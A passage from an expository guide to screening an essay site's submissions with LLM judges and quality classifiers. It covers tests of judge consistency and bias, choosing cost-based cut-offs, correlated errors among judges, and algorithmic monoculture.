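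But educational value is a narrower standard than quality. The filter kept relatively more pages about education and history and fewer about entertainment, business and travel. The developers also measured *perplexity*, which is lower when a model predicts a text better. On tweets in African American English, perplexity was 247 for a model trained on the unfiltered collection and 575 for one trained on FineWeb-Edu. On a comparison set of tweets by white users, it was 99 and 192. The filter made the models worse at predicting both sets, and proportionally more so for African American English.

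The classifier can also make its own mistakes. On held-out pages it had an F1 score of 82%, which combines the share of its acceptances that were right with the share of acceptable pages it found. A page counted as acceptable if Llama gave it at least 3, whether or not a teacher would agree. Suppose the essay site's LLM judge agrees with the editor on 90% of stories, and a small classifier agrees with the judge on 90%. If their errors are independent, the classifier agrees with the editor on only 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%. The site should compare the classifier directly with the editor.

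Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, tested how much the score depended on style. They had an LLM rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia while keeping the information the same. About 5% to 7% of the pages, depending on which of three classifiers was used, went from failing to passing at a cut-off of 3. Some of this may be legitimate, since the FineWeb-Edu prompt rewards clear and organised writing, but these pages passed without teaching anything new.

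The same researchers had students grade 100 pages using the FineWeb-Edu prompt. The students' grades averaged 0.77 points lower than an LLM's, which suggests that some of the classifier's faults came from the grades it was trained on. The gap may be smaller on ordinary pages, because the researchers picked pages whose scores changed most after rewriting.

Length is another problem for a site using such a classifier on fiction. The small model behind FineWeb-Edu's classifier reads at most 512 tokens at a time, so the classifier will score only the opening of a 4,000-word story unless the site splits the story up and combines the scores.

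### Newer versions of the hybrid

Several recent projects have kept FineWeb-Edu's method but changed the standard. *Gaperon* (2025), a report on a set of French and English language models, describes a classifier that rates pages as low, medium or high quality. Its criteria, which include grammar and whether the language suits the audience, are closer to what the essay site needs. The classifier was trained on 500,000 pages graded by an LLM and reached an F1 score of 75% against those grades.

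Training a second classifier can make the filter faster. *MoganBert-TR* (2026), which describes a Turkish language model, had an LLM grade about 6,000 documents from 0 to 5 and trained a classifier on the grades. The classifier matched the LLM's exact grade 71% of the time and came within one point 94% of the time, but it was too slow. *MoganBert-TR* therefore used the first classifier's decisions on about 480,000 documents to train a second, which was about 90 times as fast and agreed with the first on 94.4% of decisions in a new batch. That agreement doesn't show how often the second classifier would agree with a Turkish reader, because it learned from the first classifier, which learned from the LLM.

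Idahl, Droste and colleagues (2026), in *propella-1*, object to using a single score. A legal analysis may be carefully reasoned but have little value in a classroom, and an educational page may be full of advertising. Their small language models instead label each document on 18 properties, such as writing quality, depth of reasoning and commercial bias. Developers can choose which properties to combine, and the researchers have released labels for more than three billion documents. On the essay site, separate labels would let the editor excuse a plain style in a very funny story, which is hard with only a total score. The largest propella model agreed well with Gemini 3 Pro on a test of 3,000 documents, but the researchers treated Gemini's labels as the correct answers and didn't check most of them against people's.

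The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), published in November by the AI company Reflection, describes one of the most thoroughly tested versions. Its developers wrote a prompt for an LLM judge that decides whether to keep a page. They checked it against a small set of hand-picked pages, including well-written pages on taboo subjects, and reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.82. They then used the judge to label several hundred thousand pages as training data for a small classifier. They included extra pages in rare formats so that the classifier would learn from more than the most common kinds of web page.

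On the hand-picked pages, the new classifier scored a good page above a bad one 91% of the time. The figure was 65% for the DataComp-LM classifier and 52%, close to chance, for FineWeb-Edu's. The developers had chosen difficult cases, so the older classifiers probably do better on ordinary pages. But filtering with the new classifier also produced better language models than filtering with DataComp-LM's, with about 1.35 times the computing efficiency on general web text.

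Reflection's developers also tested how much text to keep. They sorted it into twenty tiers by score. Their smallest models did best with the top three tiers and their largest test models with the top six. For the final model, which trained on much more text, they kept nine tiers, or 45% of the web text, and repeated the better tiers more often. FineWeb-Edu had kept less than a tenth of its collection. The increase is partly because bigger models need more text, but it also fits Nait Saada and colleagues' view that the filter is mainly useful for removing bad pages.

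## Testing whether the machine is consistent

Before the essay site lets a scoring model reject anyone's work, somebody should test it. Most of the tests need no new labels from the editor. The engineers change something that shouldn't affect the verdict and count how many verdicts change.

| Test | What to do | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat | Score the same story several times | Random variation |
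| Order | Swap two stories in a comparison, or shuffle a rubric's criteria | A preference for a position |
| Wording | Rephrase the instructions but keep their meaning | Verdicts that depend on phrasing |
| Layout | Add or remove headings, bullet points and bold type | Sensitivity to appearance |
| Length | Pad the story without improving it | A reward for length |
| Reason | Compare the written reason with the verdict | Explanations that don't match the score |

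An LLM judge needs all six tests, but a quality classifier mainly needs the layout and length tests, because it takes no instructions and normally gives the same text the same score every time.

Judging two hundred stories twice is enough for a rough estimate of how often verdicts change. If 10% change, the true rate for similar stories is probably between 6% and 14%. The sample should include plenty of stories near the cut-off, because almost any judge will give the same verdict twice on an obvious case, such as an empty submission.

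### Scoring the same story again

The repeat test comes first because random variation affects the results of the other tests. If 8% of verdicts change when the engineers change nothing, seeing 10% change after they reword the instructions is weak evidence that wording matters.

Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had two small OpenAI models choose the better of two answers to each of 29 tasks, and repeated each comparison 50 times. On average, 13.6% of a model's verdicts differed from its most common verdict on the same task. Most of the variation came from a minority of tasks. Each model gave the same verdict all 50 times on roughly a third of the tasks, but on 28% of them, more than a fifth of its verdicts differed from the most common one. The answers in each pair were deliberately close in quality, so this was a harder test than most filters face.

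Some of this variation comes from the *temperature*, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks words. At a temperature of 0, the figure fell to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. Yagubyan attributes the rest to how the company's servers process requests.

Small variations in scores can greatly change a ranking. *LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition* (2026) describes a judge that scored eight versions of each of 39 tables three times. All three scores matched in 68.6% of the 312 cases, but the same version or versions came top every time for only 16 of the 39 tables. A site that publishes its ten best stories each week should therefore score the same stories twice and check whether the top ten stay the same.

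Taking a majority vote over several runs helps, with diminishing returns. In Yagubyan's data, a single verdict matched the majority of all 50 runs about 87% of the time, and a majority of 11 votes matched it 95% of the time. Extra votes help least on the stories where the judge's verdict varies most. If a judge accepts a story 60% of the time, a majority of 11 votes will accept it only about 75% of the time. It may be more efficient to send such a story to the editor, who might disagree with the judge's usual verdict anyway.

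Whether a judge receives a rubric's criteria together or one at a time also affects how repeatable its verdicts are. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) had two judges, a small Qwen model and the larger GPT-OSS-20B, check medical and scientific answers against rubrics. They requested each verdict five times and measured agreement across the ten possible pairs. Asking about all the criteria at once reduced agreement in seven of eight settings.

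Ratings from 0 to 10 were more repeatable than true-or-false verdicts, again in seven of eight settings. But the measure counts two ratings one point apart as 90% agreement and opposite true-or-false verdicts as 0%, so the measure itself may account for some of the difference. A site with a fixed cut-off should count how often repeated ratings move a story across it.

### Swapping the order

*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges on pairs of chatbot answers from MT-Bench, a dataset that includes human preferences, and showed them each pair in both orders. An unbiased judge would choose the first answer half the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro missed that rate by 0.2 percentage points, GPT-5.4 by 8.3 and the small Qwen 3 8B by 19.2. Yet Qwen 3 8B was the most repeatable judge in the study, with a reliability of 0.992 out of 1.

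A judge can do well on one collection of texts and badly on another. Claude Haiku 4.5 was only 4.1 points from an even split in Norman and colleagues' test. *BayesJudge* (2026) reports 908 pairs of news summaries on which the same model's choice depended on the order. It chose the second summary both times in 794 of them and the first both times in one. Those counts leave out the pairs it judged consistently, so they are better evidence of the direction of the bias than of how common it was.

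Weaker models can be very inconsistent. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that swapping the order of the answers in 1,120 pairs produced inconsistent verdicts 25.3% of the time for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and 76.2% of the time for Llama 3 8B. In *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026), the figure for GPT-4o-mini was 78.7% on one collection of long texts, which are closer to what the essay site receives. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026), which used texts that teachers had compared for ease of understanding, found this inconsistency mainly in pairs that were close on the teachers' scale.

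A filter that scores one story at a time avoids this problem, but the order of the criteria can still matter. When Zhang and colleagues gave the small Qwen judge a whole rubric at once, it marked more criteria as met, particularly those at the beginning and in the middle of the list. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) describes a way to deal with order effects inside a rubric by rotating the criteria, or the list of possible scores, so that each appears equally often in every position. The essay site could do the same with a few hundred stories and check whether stories pass "no padding" more often when it comes first.

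### Rewording the instructions

"Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following statement accurate?" ask for the same thing. Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, tested 25 judges on 880 items with pairs of instructions like these. Each judge received each wording twice, so the researchers could subtract its ordinary inconsistency:

cost of rewording = agreement between wordings − agreement when the same wording is repeated

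On average, rewording reduced agreement by 18.1 percentage points when judges rated the coherence of summaries from 1 to 5. The reduction was 5.7 points for factual accuracy, 4.5 for choosing the better answer and 3.4 for choosing the more relevant passage. Agreement on coherence still fell the most when the researchers reduced its scale to two levels, so the finer scale wasn't the only cause.

Four of the judges' results for coherence show why the subtraction needs care:

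| Judge | Same wording repeated | Different wording | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 100% | 66.8% | −33.2 points |
| Claude Haiku | 99.8% | 79.2% | −20.6 points |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 90.2% | 84.0% | −6.2 points |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 67.0% | 61.6% | −5.4 points |

DeepSeek V4 Flash has the smallest difference only because it was so inconsistent to begin with. Each task's average therefore excludes judges whose agreement on repeats was below 90%.

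In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) gave five models five versions of each instruction across 12 datasets. Agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.89 when the wording stayed the same. Across different wordings, it averaged 0.47 for judging whether answers were correct, 0.69 for whether the evidence supported them, and 0.26 to 0.39 for more subjective or open-ended judgements, such as whether a reply was interesting. Ten people given the same set of rewordings reached 0.80.

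Some of the rewordings weren't exact equivalents. One version asked whether a reply was understandable and another whether it was clear and easy to comprehend, and a reply that takes effort to follow can still be understandable. But the people saw such differences too, and their agreement fell much less.

Changing the answer format can have a similar effect. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues, 2026) traces part of the inconsistency between 1-to-5 ratings and true-or-false labels to the last stage of processing, where the model converts its assessment into the requested format. The site should test the exact answer format it will use.

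Subasic and colleagues found that no wording was consistently best, and that combining verdicts from several wordings made the results more stable. The essay site could score each borderline story under three versions of the rubric and have the editor read any story whose verdict differs between versions.

The site should run these tests on its own submissions and repeat them after each edit to the rubric. *When Rubrics Backfire* found that edits can pass a benchmark and still shift verdicts on other material. Public rankings of judges are a poor substitute because a judge's rank can depend heavily on the benchmark. Among the 21 judges Norman and colleagues tested, Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth on MT-Bench but second from last on JudgeBench, where one answer in each pair is objectively correct.

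### Changing the layout and the length

In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) gave five judges pairs of answers with the same content, one in plain prose and the other in markdown, a simple code for headings, bullet points and bold type. In a separate set of 50 pairs, one answer was about 2.8 times as long as the other but added no facts. The judges could call a tie, which was the right verdict in both tests. Each score below is the share of pairs in which the judge chose the markdown or longer answer, minus the share in which it chose the plain or shorter one.

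| Judge | Preference for markdown | Preference for the longer answer |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | +0.44 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 |

Markdown might make an answer easier to read, so Soumik asked two people to judge 30 of the pairs. They chose the markdown version 57% of the time on average, while every AI judge except GPT-4o chose it 73% to 97% of the time. The human sample is small, but the gap is large. Stories seldom have bullet points, but they do have chapter headings, blank lines and italics, and the site can convert every story to one plain format before scoring.

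The results for length seem to conflict with Norman and colleagues' study, in which the correlation between length and verdict was below 0.011 for all 21 judges, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was in both studies. Norman and colleagues used ordinary answers, in which a longer one may really be better or worse, while Soumik padded the longer ones on purpose. The near-zero correlations are also surprising. Bellibatlu and colleagues found that people chose the longer answer in about 70% of the MT-Bench comparisons they used, and most of Norman and colleagues' judges matched people's choices more than 80% of the time, so those judges ought to choose the longer answer fairly often.

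Soumik's experiment is therefore the better model for the essay site. It also included 25 pairs in which the shorter answer had been cut off partway, and all five judges chose the complete answer at least 88% of the time. The site needs to test with both padded and cut-off stories, because a judge that marked down every long story would pass a test that used only padding.

Training can reduce these biases. *FairJudge* (Yang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) trained a judge partly on examples that differed only in features such as order, length and formatting. The judge's agreement with human labels on one test rose from about 70% to 77%, though other parts of the training contributed to the gain.

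### Comparing the reason with the verdict

If an LLM judge writes that a story "says everything three times" and then passes it on the criterion "no padding", either the reason or the verdict is wrong. Zhang and colleagues looked for such mismatches by giving another LLM the answer, the criterion, the reason and the verdict, and asking it whether the reason supported the verdict.

Reasons supported true-or-false verdicts more often than they supported ratings in seven of eight settings. Reasons and verdicts also matched better in seven of eight settings when the judge gave its verdict first. A model that has already written "false" can easily produce an explanation that fits. Judges were also more accurate in most settings when they gave the verdict first, as measured against three stronger models, although people usually ask for the reason first in the hope of improving the verdict. Judges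 that gave no reason had the most repeatable verdicts.

A reason may support the verdict without having influenced it. A better test is to fix the fault and score the story again. If the reason given for rejecting a story is that its third paragraph is padding, the engineers can delete that paragraph. If the story still fails for padding, the reason was wrong or incomplete, and the site shouldn't send it to the writer as an explanation.

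### Whether the judge follows the rubric

A judge could pass every test so far and still ignore the editor's rubric, applying a preference it acquired in training. *Evaluating the Evaluator* (Murugadoss, Poelitz et al., 2025) studied this by giving LLMs increasingly detailed instructions. The first version was only a request to rate quality, the second named a criterion such as "logicality", and the third added a definition and a description of each score. The researchers also tried perplexity, which measures how predictable a text is to a model and needs no instructions. They compared the results of all four methods with human ratings on 34 criteria from eight datasets, two of them collections of stories.

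| Instructions | GPT-4 Turbo, all datasets | All models, *Hanna* stories | All models, *TheNextChapter* stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (predictability) | not measured | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| "Quality" only | 0.41 | 0.23 | 0.19 |
| Name of the criterion | 0.47 | 0.26 | 0.27 |
| Full rubric | 0.47 | 0.32 | 0.34 |

Murugadoss and colleagues conclude that full rubrics improved the overall correlation between the models' ratings and human ratings by at most 4%. On criteria of textual quality, such as fluency, the text's predictability alone had a correlation of 0.51 with human ratings, compared with 0.44 for the models' ratings.

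The essay site shouldn't replace its judge with a measure of predictability. Fluent writing is usually predictable, but so are clichés, and a story in an unusual voice would score badly. Rubrics also look more promising for stories, where full rubrics did best on both collections and helped most with criteria such as empathy and surprise, which are closer to what the editor cares about. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so newer ones may follow instructions better.

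GPT-4 Turbo may have gained nothing from the full rubrics because it didn't follow them, or because it already judged "coherence" in much the way the human raters did. The study can't fully separate these explanations. To tell them apart, the site needs instructions that go against the judge's likely preference. It could tell the judge to favour long, ornate sentences and score a hundred stories, then tell it to favour short, plain sentences and score the same stories again. If the ranking hardly changes, the judge isn't following the instructions.

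Zhang and colleagues ran a similar test for a different purpose. They told judges to be strict about evidence, then lenient, and counted an unchanged verdict as a strength, but a judge that ignored both instructions would get a perfect score.

The site can also check whether the judge scores each criterion separately. Sunkavalli uses the term *halo* for sub-scores that rise and fall together more than the writers' abilities would explain. If padding the middle of a story lowers the score for its unchanged ending, the separate scores probably reflect little more than one overall impression.

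### Why a copy can be better than the original

Consistency is valuable in itself, because a simple model of a judge can be more accurate than the judge. In *Man Versus Model of Man* (1970), the psychologist Lewis Goldberg studied 29 clinicians who had judged from personality test results whether each of 861 patients was psychotic or neurotic. For each clinician, he fitted a formula that predicted the clinician's judgements from a weighted sum of the test scores. He did not use the true diagnoses to fit the formulas, but the formulas' average correlation with those diagnoses was 0.31, compared with 0.28 for the clinicians.

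The usual explanation is that the formula leaves out random error. Suppose an editor's score for a story is *m* + *e*, where *m* is the editor's settled opinion and *e* is the effect of tiredness, mood or the previous story. A model that recovers *m* exactly gives the same score on a bad day as on a good one. If *e* is unrelated to the story's real quality,

*r*(editor, quality) = *r*(model, quality) × *r*(model, editor)

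where *r* is a correlation. If the model's correlation is 0.5 with quality and 0.8 with the editor's scores, the editor's own correlation with quality is only 0.4.

Robyn Dawes, another psychologist, gave a reason to doubt that this is the whole explanation. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), he reported that formulas with random weights of the right sign averaged 0.30 on Goldberg's problem, and formulas with equal weights reached 0.34. Much of the advantage may therefore come from adding up relevant measurements consistently, regardless of whose judgement the weights imitate.

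Both results depend on having the relevant measurements. The clinicians worked from the same test scores as the formulas, while an editor reads the whole story. If the editor notices a flaw that the model can't detect, then part of *e* reflects the editor's knowledge, and leaving it out makes the model worse.

A model also applies the editor's systematic errors every time. Suppose the editor dislikes dialect and rejects 70% of the good stories written in it, accepting the rest on more generous days. A classifier that always predicts the editor's most likely verdict will reject all the good dialect stories. The editor's random error gave those writers some chance of acceptance, which the classifier removes. The repeat test wouldn't reveal this problem.

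## Setting the cut-off and counting the errors

Suppose the essay site's scoring model has passed its tests and gives a story a 60% chance of being good. Whether the site should publish it depends on how bad publishing a poor story would be compared with rejecting a good one, and the site can't work that out from the stories themselves.

Philosophers of science have argued over a similar point since the 1950s. Some said that scientists make a value judgement whenever they accept a hypothesis, because how sure they need to be depends on how serious a mistake would be. Others replied that scientists can report a probability and leave the decision to somebody else. A scoring model can also report a probability, but a filter has to publish or reject, so whoever sets its cut-off decides what probability is high enough.

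### Choosing a cut-off from the costs

The usual rule, set out by Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, is to choose the verdict with the lowest expected cost. Let *p* be the probability that a story is good, *F* the cost of a false pass and *R* the cost of a false rejection. Publishing the story costs (1 − *p*)*F* on average and rejecting it costs *pR*, so the site should publish when

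*p* > *F* / (*F* + *R*)

If the two errors are equally bad, the cut-off is 0.5. If the editor thinks losing a good story is four times as bad as publishing a poor one, the cut-off is 1/5, or 0.2. The site will then publish many stories that are more likely to be poor than good. Netflix, which prefers false rejections to false acceptances, would need a cut-off above 0.5.

Only the relative badness of the two errors matters, so the editor can estimate it by asking how many poor stories they would accept to save one good one. Every cut-off implies an answer, though an editor may dislike the question. A site that uses 0.6 is treating a false pass as one and a half times as bad as a false rejection. False passes affect readers and false rejections affect writers, so an editor who hears mostly from readers may set the cut-off too high.

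The formula works only if the scores are *calibrated*, meaning that about 60% of the stories with a score of 0.6 are good. *To do or not to do* (2021) warns that ranking items in the right order isn't enough. For example, the scores from a classifier trained on equal numbers of favourites and ordinary submissions don't reflect how common good stories are.

With uncalibrated scores, the site has to bring in the share of poor stories itself. *Parametric ROC Analysis and Optimal Cutoff Selection* (2026) does this for medical tests by adding up the cost of both errors at each possible cut-off *c*. If *g* and *b* are the shares of good and poor stories among submissions, the essay site's version is

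cost(*c*) = *R* × *g* × (share of good stories below *c*) + *F* × *b* × (share of poor stories above *c*)

At the best cut-off, a slight change in *c* adds as much to one part as it takes from the other. This happens at the score that is *Rg*/*Fb* times as common among poor stories as among good ones. If the errors are equally bad and 5% of submissions are poor, that ratio is 0.95/0.05 = 19. If 30% are poor, it is about 2.3. The site therefore needs stronger evidence to reject a story when poor stories are rarer.

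The site can also label a few thousand stories, try every cut-off on them and keep the one whose errors do the least harm overall. *Vandalism Detection in Wikipedia* (2010) compared this method with the formula, using a filter that flags damaging edits. The cut-off that worked best on labelled edits was consistently higher than the one from the formula. If wrongly flagging a good edit was more than 30 times as bad as missing a damaging one, the best cut-off was 1, the highest possible score, and the filter was no use.

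### Ten million items

Suppose a much bigger site receives 10 million items, and its filter catches 90% of the poor ones and passes 95% of the good ones.

| | If 5% are poor | If 30% are poor |
|---|---|---|
| Poor items | 500,000 | 3,000,000 |
| Poor items rejected | 450,000 | 2,700,000 |
| False passes | 50,000 | 300,000 |
| Good items | 9,500,000 | 7,000,000 |
| False rejections | 475,000 | 350,000 |
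| Share of rejections that are mistakes | 51% | 11% |

The filter wrongly rejects only one good item in twenty. When 5% of the items are poor, more than half of its rejections are still mistakes, because there are nineteen times as many good items as poor ones. When 30% are poor, about one rejection in nine is a mistake.

With 5% poor items, the filter makes 525,000 errors altogether. If the site published everything, it would make 500,000. So if the two errors are equally bad, the site would do better to switch the filter off. With 30% poor items, the filter reduces the errors from 3 million to 650,000 and is worth having unless a false rejection is nearly eight times as bad as a false pass.

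A more lenient cut-off may make the filter worthwhile. Suppose the filter then passes 99% of good items but catches only 70% of poor ones. If 5% of 10 million items are poor, it makes 95,000 false rejections and 150,000 false passes, about half as many errors as there would be without a filter.

A good result on a balanced test set can therefore be misleading. *ROC Analyses Based on Measuring Evidence* (2021) makes the same point about medical tests, which can separate sick from healthy people fairly well overall and still not be useful if the disease is rare. The share of poor items can also change within a site. If the engineers add a simple rule that removes most of the spam before the classifier runs, far fewer of the items it receives will be poor, and a larger share of its rejections will be mistakes.

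### A fixed score or the top fraction

The site could publish the top 10% of each week's submissions instead of using a fixed cut-off. A story that scores 0.62 would get in during a quiet week when the top 10% starts at 0.55, but not in the week after a big writing competition, when it starts at 0.71. With a fixed cut-off of 0.6, the story would get in both times.

If the site keeps a fixed fraction of submissions, it knows roughly how much it will publish, and it doesn't matter whether the judge is harsh or lenient, as long as it ranks the stories in the right order. But the fraction stays the same however many submissions are poor. If the site rejects the bottom 10% and only 5% of submissions are poor, at least half of its rejections will be mistakes, even if the ranking is perfect. If 30% are poor, at least 22% of what it publishes will be poor.

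Publishing a fixed fraction of submissions also lets junk lower the standard. If somebody submits 10,000 worthless machine-written stories in a week that already has 10,000 ordinary ones, the top 10% grows from 1,000 stories to 2,000, and the site publishes 1,000 ordinary stories it would otherwise have rejected. Publishing a fixed number avoids this. The site could also require a minimum score and publish the best stories above it until it runs out of space. It should tell writers when lack of space was the reason for a rejection.

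### Sending the middle to a person

The site has a third option, which is to ask the editor. Let *h* be the cost of having the editor read one story, and assume for now that the editor is always right. Elkan's rule then says that the editor should read a story when this costs less than either automatic verdict, which is when

*h*/*R* < *p* < 1 − *h*/*F*

Suppose the site gives a false pass a weight of 1, a false rejection a weight of 4 and a reading by the editor a weight of 0.2. It should reject stories scoring below 0.05, publish those scoring above 0.8 and send the rest to the editor. If a reading had a weight of 0.8 or more, no stories would go to the editor.

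The editor isn't always right, however. If the editor misjudges 12% of stories, the band shrinks considerably, to between about 0.09 and 0.5. Above 0.5, the editor's time and occasional wrong rejections together outweigh the benefit of catching poor stories.

The editor's time usually limits the band further. At two minutes a story, an editor with ten hours a week can read 300 stories a week, or about 1.6% of a million submissions a year. Reading is most useful at the cut-off, where the automatic verdict has the highest expected cost, so the site should start there and work outwards until the editor's hours run out. With these costs and an editor who misjudges 12% of stories, the band should extend further above the cut-off than below it, because a story at 0.47 is about as useful to read as one at 0.1. *Adaptive Learning for the Resource-Constrained Classification Problem* (2022) similarly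 adjusts a cost-based threshold to fit limited resources.

Small variations in the score also matter most near the cut-off. Suppose the cut-off is 0.6 and repeated scores for the same story have a standard deviation of 0.03. A story that averages 0.61 will fail about 37% of the time, while one that averages 0.70 will almost never fail. If the average scores of a million stories are spread evenly between 0 and 1, scoring them all again would change about 34,000 verdicts, nearly all on stories within 0.1 of the cut-off.

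These changes do the site little harm, because at a well-chosen cut-off the two verdicts have about the same expected loss. For the writers, though, the result depends on luck. A band covering two standard deviations on each side of the cut-off, from 0.54 to 0.66, would contain 120,000 stories. Averaging nine scores for each story would narrow the band to between 0.58 and 0.62, if the variations are independent, but it would still contain 40,000 stories, and the editor can read fewer than 16,000. The site would have to hire more readers or leave some of the cases to luck.

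It might be tempted to use a panel of LLM judges instead, and to trust any verdict on which they all agree. But judges that make the same mistakes provide less evidence than their number suggests. If the average correlation between the errors of *k* judges is ρ, they are worth about

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)ρ)

independent judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.39 among nine LLMs, which makes them worth about 2.2. All nine were wrong on 51 items, about 5% of the test, when independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item.

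Choosing more varied judges helps only a little. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten judges provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones, and that changing the model family or the style of the instructions didn't remove the shared errors. Pairs of judges that differed only in their random training seed had error correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models.

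Some of the shared errors may come from the rubric. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) gave three LLM judges 84 cases that a cheaper kind of model had confidently got wrong. The judges repeated the mistake in 218 of 252 verdicts, compared with about 121 expected. One explanation the paper offers is that all the models read the criterion the same way, so they all err when the human label departs from its wording. For example, a panel given the essay site's first version of "no padding" could unanimously reject the story about the man and his phone.

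### When every site uses the same filter

When an editor rejects stories that open with a dream, their writers lose one outlet, but they lose a hundred if a hundred sites use the same model and it rejects those stories too. Computer scientists call this *algorithmic monoculture*, by analogy with planting a single crop that one disease could wipe out.

In 2022, the philosopher Kathleen Creel and the law professor Deborah Hellman argued that monoculture in hiring and lending does a harm of its own. They think an employer with a silly but harmless criterion doesn't wrong the people it rejects, because employers have no general duty to applicants to choose well. (Racial discrimination is wrong for other reasons.) But every system makes mistakes. When many employers use the same system, or systems trained on the same data, the mistakes fall on the same people every time and may shut them out of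 much of the job market. An exclusion that serious needs a justification. A silly criterion can't provide one, since it doesn't even serve the employer. A sensible criterion provides some justification, though perhaps not enough.

Suppose each of ten sites has a 30% chance of rejecting a particular good story. The chance that all ten reject it is 0.3¹⁰, about six in a million, if they decide independently, but 30% if they share a model. Creel and Hellman accept that the harm is less serious when the opportunity matters less. Rejection by every essay site is not as bad as long-term unemployment, although it might end a writer's career.

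Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed that a shared model can also make the choices worse. In their example, two firms take turns, in a random order, to hire the best remaining candidate. Each can use its own recruiter or an algorithm that is more accurate than either recruiter. If both use the algorithm, the second firm gets the second candidate in a ranking that may already have been wrong about the first. It would get an independent judgement by using its own recruiter. Under fairly natural conditions, there is always some level of accuracy at which both firms prefer the algorithm but would hire better people on average if neither used it.

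The loss may be small. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) bounded it and concluded that monoculture is "not that bad". Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, dispute the argument about exclusion. If 100 people apply for 90 jobs, ten will go without however many algorithms the employers use, although monoculture changes who those ten are.

This reply depends on how opportunities are shared out. Hedden and Raghavan concede that monoculture shuts out more people if everyone above a fixed score gets in, or if one person can win everywhere, as with film awards. Literary magazines are like employers if each prints twelve stories and never one that has appeared elsewhere. But when websites publish everything scoring above 0.6, a shared model can increase the number of writers who get nothing.

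The best evidence from real decisions comes from *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026), which Creel co-wrote. The researchers obtained 4 million job applications to 156 employers, all screened by one company, pymetrics. Applicants played online games, and a model for each position recommended against anyone who scored below 0.5. Among people who applied for ten positions, 4% received a negative recommendation for all ten. Applicants would have needed to apply for 25 positions to bring that figure below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent. By contrast, the researchers found that rejections in an earlier experiment, with 83,000 applications to large American firms, closely matched what independent decisions would produce.

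Some applicants who were rejected repeatedly may have been unsuitable for every job they chose, so their rejections were not necessarily errors. But the researchers also ran every applicant through every model, and each person got at least one recommendation.

Using different LLMs may not prevent shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that, on one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models had more errors in common. The researchers then simulated 20 firms that each used a randomly chosen LLM and interviewed the top quarter of applicants. About 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with 0.3% if the firms had chosen independently. But when each applicant could take only one job, the firms hired best by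 using the latest models, because the gain in accuracy outweighed the loss of variety.

Agreement between models can reflect both good judgement and shared prejudice. *Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) compared ten LLMs before and after post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. The share of candidates whom at least nine of the ten models tended to reject rose from 5.6% to 17.3%, mainly because the models agreed more for reasons unrelated to race, sex or age, probably including candidates' qualifications. But most of the models also became less favourable to older people, and after post-training the share was 20.1% for older candidates and 14.5% for younger ones.

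Researchers can also mistake hard questions for shared faults. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) reanalysed the multiple-choice results and found that most of the excess agreement disappeared, and some of it reversed, once they allowed for how hard each question was. However, they had to estimate difficulty from the models' own answers, so a question that all the models got wrong because of a shared fault would also look hard. The essay site can partly avoid this problem by checking whether its human readers disagree about the stories that every judge gets wrong.

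The objection Hedden and Raghavan take most seriously is about learning. If one shared system underrates a new kind of story, nobody publishes it or finds out that readers like it. In their simulations, groups that learned separately were collectively more likely to discover the best option than one group that shared everything.

Creel and Hellman suggest keeping several models that are about equally accurate and choosing one at random for each decision, which spreads the errors among different people with little loss of accuracy. Hedden and Raghavan point out that averaging the models into one can give better decisions than using them separately. But if every site used the same average, a writer it wrongly rejected would still be rejected everywhere. The essay site can average several judges to make its verdicts more accurate, and train or check them on its own editor's labels so that its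 mistakes are less likely to match other sites'. It could also publish a few low-scoring stories chosen at random, which would give some unlucky writers a chance and show the editor what the filter has been missing.

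## Replacing the scoring model

Sooner or later the essay site will replace its scoring model, perhaps because a newer one is cheaper or because the supplier has withdrawn the old one. Even if the rubric and the cut-off stay the same, the new model may change which pieces the site publishes, without anyone having decided that it should.

A newer or larger judge is not necessarily more accurate. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) tested Qwen3 judges of increasing size and successive releases of another model, MiniMax, on four sets of judgements. Only the step from the smallest Qwen3 judge to the next size up gave a robust gain in accuracy.

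### How a new model can change the verdicts

Zhang and Yang distinguish three kinds of change, each with its own remedy. Suppose the old model gave stories A, B and C scores of 4, 6 and 8. With a cut-off of 7, the site published only C.

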